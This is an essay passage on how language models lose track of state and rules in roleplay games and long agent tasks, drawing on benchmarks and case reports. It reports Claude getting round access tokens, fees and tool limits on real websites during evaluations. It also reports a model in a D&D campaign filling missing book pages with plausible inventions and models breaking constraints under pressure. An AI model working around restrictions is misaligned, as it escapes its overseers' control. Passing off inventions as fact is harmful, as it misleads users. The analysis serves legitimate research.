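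The same guide is for players whose stories become incoherent or lose important details. In its main example, the player entered a room five actions ago, but the model receives only the last two actions. However many cards describe the room, they don't record that the player is in it, so the model may have the player walk in again or put them somewhere else. Because facts about the world can't replace a record of the current situation, Latitude advises players to keep their notes short so that the recent story gets most of the space.

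Long notes can also push rules out of the context. When the context overflows, the software cuts Story Cards and history first. If that isn't enough, it shortens or removes the Story Summary, then the AI Instructions, then the Plot Essentials and finally the Author's Note. If a player has put the rule of one try per lock in the AI Instructions, a long character description in the Plot Essentials could cause the software to remove it.

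A model may still get a fact wrong when the fact is in its context. Latitude's *Why does the AI forget or mix things up?* (2024) recommends putting important details where the model will always see them, but says this won't always work. It also says that seeing a name such as Bob makes the model more likely to give other characters the same name. If the model gets something wrong, players can ask for another reply, make their notes more specific or correct the text themselves.

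These help pages describe kinds of failure but not how often they happen. They still show what a product relies on after years of use. AI Dungeon avoids abruptly losing everything outside the context window, but it gradually loses information through summaries, failed matches and deletion. Players have to catch the remaining errors, which may be acceptable in a game where anyone can rewrite the last line.

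### Missing pages in a Dragon Heist campaign

A memory system can preserve only the information that reaches it. *Building a D&D Dungeon Master out of Claude* (Laan, 2026) describes 12 sessions of the published D&D adventure *Waterdeep: Dragon Heist*, run with Claude. Laan, a cloud consultant, adapted an open-source project that gives Claude a game master's persona and a rulebook to consult. People rolled the dice and made the final decisions, while Claude tracked hit points and possessions, looked up rules and voiced characters.

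Between sessions, the system stored each character's condition, the unresolved plot threads and a list of past corrections in files. One correction was that the campaign used experience points, and Claude didn't repeat that mistake. Claude followed other instructions less reliably. Laan told it in eight different ways to keep game terms out of its written recaps, but the recap of the first session still had a character who "rolled his initiative in his head".

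The most damaging mistake happened in the first session. The adventure describes a large warehouse with several rooms and a series of encounters, but Claude ran it as a single room and placed a captured man there for the party to find. In the book, the kidnappers have already taken him elsewhere, and the search for him is meant to last several sessions. Claude's change removed that storyline, and the group realised this only much later.

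Around session ten, Laan converted the adventure's PDF again and found that the original import had silently skipped large parts of the book. Claude had been filling the gaps with plausible inventions. Laan had learned to question it, but kept falling for other mistakes, including a magic item the party never received and an invented backstory for a character.

This is one person's account of one campaign, so it can't show how often such things happen. It also doesn't name the version of Claude or compare it with another model. The cause is still clear enough to distinguish this fault from forgetting, because Claude had never received the pages. A better memory would have preserved the invention more faithfully, since the rescue in the warehouse had really happened in the game. MOOM would have put it in a plot summary, and AI Dungeon would have stored it as a memory and retrieved it whenever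 the man came up.

Laan fixed this with a ledger of what was in the book, what had happened in play and how to reconcile the two. Claude used the ledger well, but had not noticed on its own that anything was missing. A simple check, such as comparing the import's headings with the book's table of contents, might have found the gap before the first session.

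## Whether game results carry over to working agents

Claude's job in the Dragon Heist campaign resembles that of an agent working for days on a codebase. In both jobs, the model has to handle new requests without breaking what is already established, much of which may no longer be in its context. If the resemblance is close enough, failures in roleplay are evidence about agents that write software or answer customers.

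Ma and colleagues make this argument for NCP-Bench. In their view, the same problem arises whenever an agent has to preserve facts, obligations and constraints while somebody keeps making open-ended requests. Their main example is a coding agent, which must not silently break existing behaviour, interfaces, tests or safety requirements when it adds a feature. The parallels might look like this (the examples are invented):

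| | Game | Coding | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established fact | A bolt hit Odo in the left knee | The server stores times in UTC | The parcel arrived on 3 May |
| Standing rule | One try per lock | Don't change the public interface | No refunds after 30 days |
| Pressure | "The bolt missed Odo" | "Just make the error go away" | "Your colleague promised me a refund" |
| Silent failure | Odo sprints up the stairs | Another program shows the wrong time | The agent pays the refund |

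The essay *A Dungeon Master as a long-horizon agent* reaches a similar view from engineering practice. Its author found that chatbots could run a convincing game for a modest number of turns before the story rambled, contradicted itself and got the rules wrong. The essay compares a game master's work with the agent-building problems of managing state, dividing up a task, organising the workflow and choosing what goes into the context. The author's company, ReadyLoop.ai, built a Dungeon Master to test its agent platform. The essay shows that developers find the comparison useful for design, but not that a model that does well at one job will do well at the other.

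The analogy between games and working agents is strongest when the game gives the model all the information it needs. In NCP-Bench, narrators contradicted facts in their prompts. A working agent also needs to act on what it has been told, especially when no test would catch a mistake.

Ma and colleagues call their approach a common way to describe the task, and say that each field must define its own commitments, state and checks. They don't claim that their scores transfer directly, so GPT-5.2's 42% survival rate after 20 turns isn't a forecast of how many coding agents will break something by their twentieth request.

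### What a working agent has that a narrator lacks

A coding agent that forgets what a function returns can open the file, and if it breaks the function, a failing test may show it the error. NCP-Bench's ledger also stored the state outside the model, but a narrator that contradicted the ledger never got an error message. The main difference may be whether the model gets feedback in time to fix its mistakes, rather than where the state is stored.

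Roleplay also rewards agents for accepting what players invent, which may contribute to the lenient rulings in Call of Cthulhu. A refund agent has no such reason to accept a customer's version of events.

Leins and colleagues suggest another difference, which they didn't test. In a conversation about a task, the user keeps bringing up the goal, whereas the friend in their experiment never restated the student's persona. This might explain why drift levelled off in earlier work on task conversations, while their simulated students kept losing symptoms until the end.

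However, users usually repeat only the goal. A user who reports a bug five times probably won't repeat the instruction to leave the public interface alone. If these objections are right, working agents should be good at pursuing the main goal and at anything a test covers, but should still stop following side conditions that nobody repeats or checks.

### Side conditions in ordinary conversations

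*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 such conditions without any characters or plots. A model might have to answer in bullet points, begin every reply with "Indeed", or never say "green" because it is the password. The researchers filled conversations of up to 50 turns with trivia questions or everyday dialogue, then asked a final question and checked whether the answer followed the instruction. Half of the final questions were deliberately difficult. For example, the model with the secret password had to say what colour grass is on a sunny day.

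The researchers also edited the assistant's earlier replies so that either all followed the instruction or all broke it. In all four models tested, these edits had more effect than whether the instruction appeared once, on every turn or not at all. The two smaller models often copied the earlier replies and so followed an instruction they had never received. The effect resembles that of dull and vivid histories on roleplay, and it means one lapse can make the next more likely.

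To see whether models could recover, Robinette and colleagues put a single bad reply into an otherwise obedient conversation, five turns before the end. The table shows how often the final answer followed the instruction:

| Model and remedy | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, no remedy | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B, no remedy | 74% | 34% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction repeated after each lapse | 79% | 78% | 76% |
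| Gemma 2 27B, more attention to the instruction | 84% | 85% | 81% |

Gemma 2's compliance with style instructions, such as using bullet points, fell from 84% to under 2%, while its compliance with security and alignment instructions fell only from 65% to 58%. Many of the security and alignment instructions prohibit a word or letter, and a model can comply with these by chance even when the instruction no longer affects its output. For example, few explanations of gene therapy would contain the word "green" even without a prohibition.

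The 50-turn trivia conversations averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, so the decline happened in a short context. But Gemma 7B didn't decline, and increasing its attention to the instruction made it do worse. All four models date from 2024, and the researchers didn't use system prompts. The experiment shows that compliance can collapse in ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show how often this happens in current models.

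Repeating the instruction worked well because the system could detect each lapse. A harness can easily check for bullet points, but it would be hard to check automatically whether an agent has stayed tactful with a grieving customer.

Models can also fail to meet a task's conditions when the task arrives in parts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) asked models to summarise a large set of documents in at most 300 words. They largely kept to the limit when everything came in one message, but often didn't when the material came over several turns.

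*StateWise* (2026) tested whether a model can keep its own list of constraints. In 240 conversations where users could change or withdraw constraints, Llama-3.1-8B followed 89% of the active ones on the first turn and 65% on the eighth. In 11% of turns after a change, it still followed withdrawn constraints, counting only those it was unlikely to satisfy by accident.

The researchers then told the model to write out the current constraints before each answer. This reduced its adherence to them by 21 percentage points, and only 0.3% of its lists were correct. They concluded that software should compile the list. Stronger models can probably do better, since NSTAgent's models wrote a record that helped them keep novels consistent. But a weak model that has to keep its own record may end up following a false one.

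### When the agent can look up what it forgot

AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, is a good test of how much stored state helps because the agent can look up a detail again in the app if a summary leaves it out. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to study compaction in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*.

They gave agents a context of about 4,000 tokens, ran each of 168 tasks twice and compared the results with runs that kept the full history. They tested OpenClaw's instructions for writing summaries and a version that they had optimised:

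| Model and history | Average success | Solved in both runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 94.0% |
| MiniMax-M3, OpenClaw's instructions | 71.4% | 59.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax-M3, optimised instructions | 77.1% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, full history | 82.7% | 73.8% | 91.7% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, OpenClaw's instructions | 46.1% | 33.3% | 58.9% |
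| Kimi-K2.7-Code, optimised instructions | 84.5% | 79.2% | 89.9% |

So stored state didn't fully protect the agents. Most products allow far more than 4,000 tokens, and the losses would probably be smaller with more room. The wording of the summary instructions also mattered a lot for Kimi. Instructions that Min and colleagues had optimised using MiniMax-M3 still brought Kimi back to roughly its full-history performance.

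To see what went wrong, the researchers restored the apps to their state at 590 points where compaction had occurred. From each point, the agent continued either with the recent history intact or with a summary. With a summary, about 11 more of every 100 first-step actions were blocked or erroneous, and the agent then repeated more actions it had already taken.

Agents were also worse at recognising that they had finished when they worked from a summary. At the last step of a task, with a context of about 2,000 tokens, they stopped in 45% of samples with a summary and 67% with the full history. When the software deleted the oldest messages instead, they stopped in 77%. A summary can apparently preserve the facts of a task but obscure how far the agent has got. AI Dungeon has a similar problem when its notes describe a room in detail but the model no longer has the information that the player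 is inside.

A follow-up by the same team, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured the harm done by individual summaries. At each compaction, the agent continued from the same point nine times with its history and nine times with the summary, with no further compaction. The harm is

*H* = P(success with the history) − P(success with the summary)

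If eight of nine attempts succeed with the history and five of nine with the summary, the estimate of *H* is 3/9, or 0.33. The researchers proved that these losses add up exactly:

P(success with compaction) = P(success without compaction) − expected sum of *H* over a run

The agent succeeded less often after 47 of the 197 compaction summaries examined in 82 runs, though with nine attempts each, some of the small differences must be due to chance. Only 11 summaries reduced the success rate by more than 50 percentage points, and most of the others made little difference to it. However, the agent took more steps after 151 of the 197 summaries, usually no more than five extra.

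This pattern makes occasional testing unreliable. The team ran GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 three times on each of 90 tasks. As the context got smaller, the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share solved at least once. In a game, one summary might omit Odo's wound while the next nine keep everything important, so a developer who tried the game once could easily miss the problem.

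### Customers, vending machines and text adventures

Tau2-bench may be the common agent benchmark closest to running a game. An agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy, much as a game master applies the rules to a player. In the retail version, the shop's database replaces the world state. Min and colleagues found the same general pattern there, with serious damage concentrated in a few summaries. Among the compaction methods they compared, their improved summary instructions also gave the highest rate of tasks solved in every run.

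Its predecessor, tau-bench, introduced a measure that counts a task as reliably solved only if the agent succeeds in all of several attempts. In 2024, Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks overall and succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. These scores are a poor guide to current models, but the measure is still useful because a shop needs its agent to apply the policy every time.

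Agents can also go wrong without pressure from customers. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each run used more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in strange loops, and it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, which suggests that lost history was not the main cause.

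In *TextQuests* (2025), by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, the model plays 25 classic text adventures and an ordinary program runs the world, reversing the usual roles in a roleplay. Models had up to 500 steps per game and kept their complete history. As the history grew, they often walked in circles or acted as if they had picked up an object they had left behind. The program kept a perfect record, but it would only reveal the mistake about the object when the model tried to use it or checked what it was carrying.

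Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. But they show that models can lose track of a situation even when they have no persona to maintain and no player lies to them. This supports the analogy between games and working agents, because it means roleplay isn't the only cause of the failures in games.

### How long tasks succeed

The strongest evidence against applying game results directly to work comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about one hour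 in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A model that can complete work that would take a skilled person more than three working days must keep track of a great deal, yet NCP-Bench narrators usually contradict themselves within an hour's play. The gap is partly due to the narrators being older models, but the two tests also measure different things.

METR scores the result, while NCP-Bench stops at the first contradiction. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a 500-step task. Its chance of finishing without any mistake is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If tests and error messages lead the agent to fix 95% of its mistakes, only 0.05% of steps leave lasting damage, and the chance of a correct result is 0.9995^500, or about 78%. NCP-Bench's scoring rule would fail more than 99% of these runs, although most would deliver working software.

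The tasks also differ in what the model has to remember. A software task may start with one clear instruction and proceed without anyone trying to change the facts. Its files hold much of the state, and many different programs may be correct. In a story, every sentence can add a fact that the rest of the story must stay consistent with, and the player has already read a mistake by the time anyone notices it.

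Even so, a model with a 27-hour time horizon fails about half the time on tasks of that length. Under the constant-risk formula that Ord originally used, it would have a 95% chance of success only on tasks of about two hours. The real figure may differ, since the risk probably isn't constant.

METR's results suggest that whether success can be checked matters more than whether the task is work or fiction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Keeping a guard in character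 is one of these harder cases, and so is much office work.

### Forgetting a rule or overriding it

When an agent breaks a rule, it may have forgotten the rule or decided to act against it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested this by having models develop ideas under constraints over five turns. When asked about the constraints after each turn, GPT-5.4 and Gemini Flash-Lite remembered them almost perfectly.

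When the prompts put pressure on the model, Flash-Lite recalled the constraints but violated them in 42% of runs at turn 1, 79% at turn 2 and 87% at turn 5. GPT-5.4's violation rate never exceeded 21%. Most of Flash-Lite's increase came at turn 2, whereas gradual forgetting should have produced a steadier rise. As with the questions about Odo's knee, though, perfect recall doesn't prove that the model was taking the rule into account when it wrote its ideas.

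Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases that look even less like forgetting. During tests and internal work, Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. In most of these cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it found other ways to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and got past limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

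An agent that had forgotten a restriction would run into it again, so an agent that finds a way around it must have registered that something was in the way. These cases are therefore closer to overriding a rule than to forgetting one, though Claude may have seen the restriction as a technical obstacle rather than a prohibition. In a game, a player who finds the armoury door locked and climbs through the window is playing well, and an agent trained to complete difficult tasks may treat a paywall the same way.

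Anthropic's report gives examples of such actions but not their frequency, and it can't show how Claude interpreted each restriction. Still, prevention depends on whether an agent forgets a rule or treats it as an obstacle. Better memory wouldn't stop an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle. That agent needs a clear instruction to stop and ask, along with permissions that also block the alternative routes.

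In the Paul incident, by contrast, the harness had stopped sending Paul's instructions, so he could neither remember nor override them. A developer who sees only the broken rule can't tell these causes apart, and should first check whether the rule was in the prompt, then what the agent did when it ran into the restriction.

### The missing correlation

The most direct test of the analogy would be to correlate models' consistency in roleplay with their performance as working agents. Ma and colleagues report no such correlation, nor do the studies of working agents by Robinette and colleagues and by Min and colleagues.

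The NCP-Bench ranking gives some reason to expect only a weak relationship between game results and performance as a working agent. GPT-4o mini lasted longer than Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5, although it is older than all four and much weaker at coding than the newest of them. It may have lasted longer partly because it tells stories slowly, so a comparison would have to account for how much happened in each story as well as how long it lasted.

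A study testing this would also need more models than the six NCP-Bench tested, because with six, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even a high correlation might only mean that stronger models are better at most things. To rule that out, researchers could compare models with similar scores on ordinary coding and reasoning tests and see whether those that keep a story consistent also break fewer side conditions in work tasks. Testing the same models with and without error messages in both settings would show how much of the gap between games and work comes from the chance to repair mistakes.
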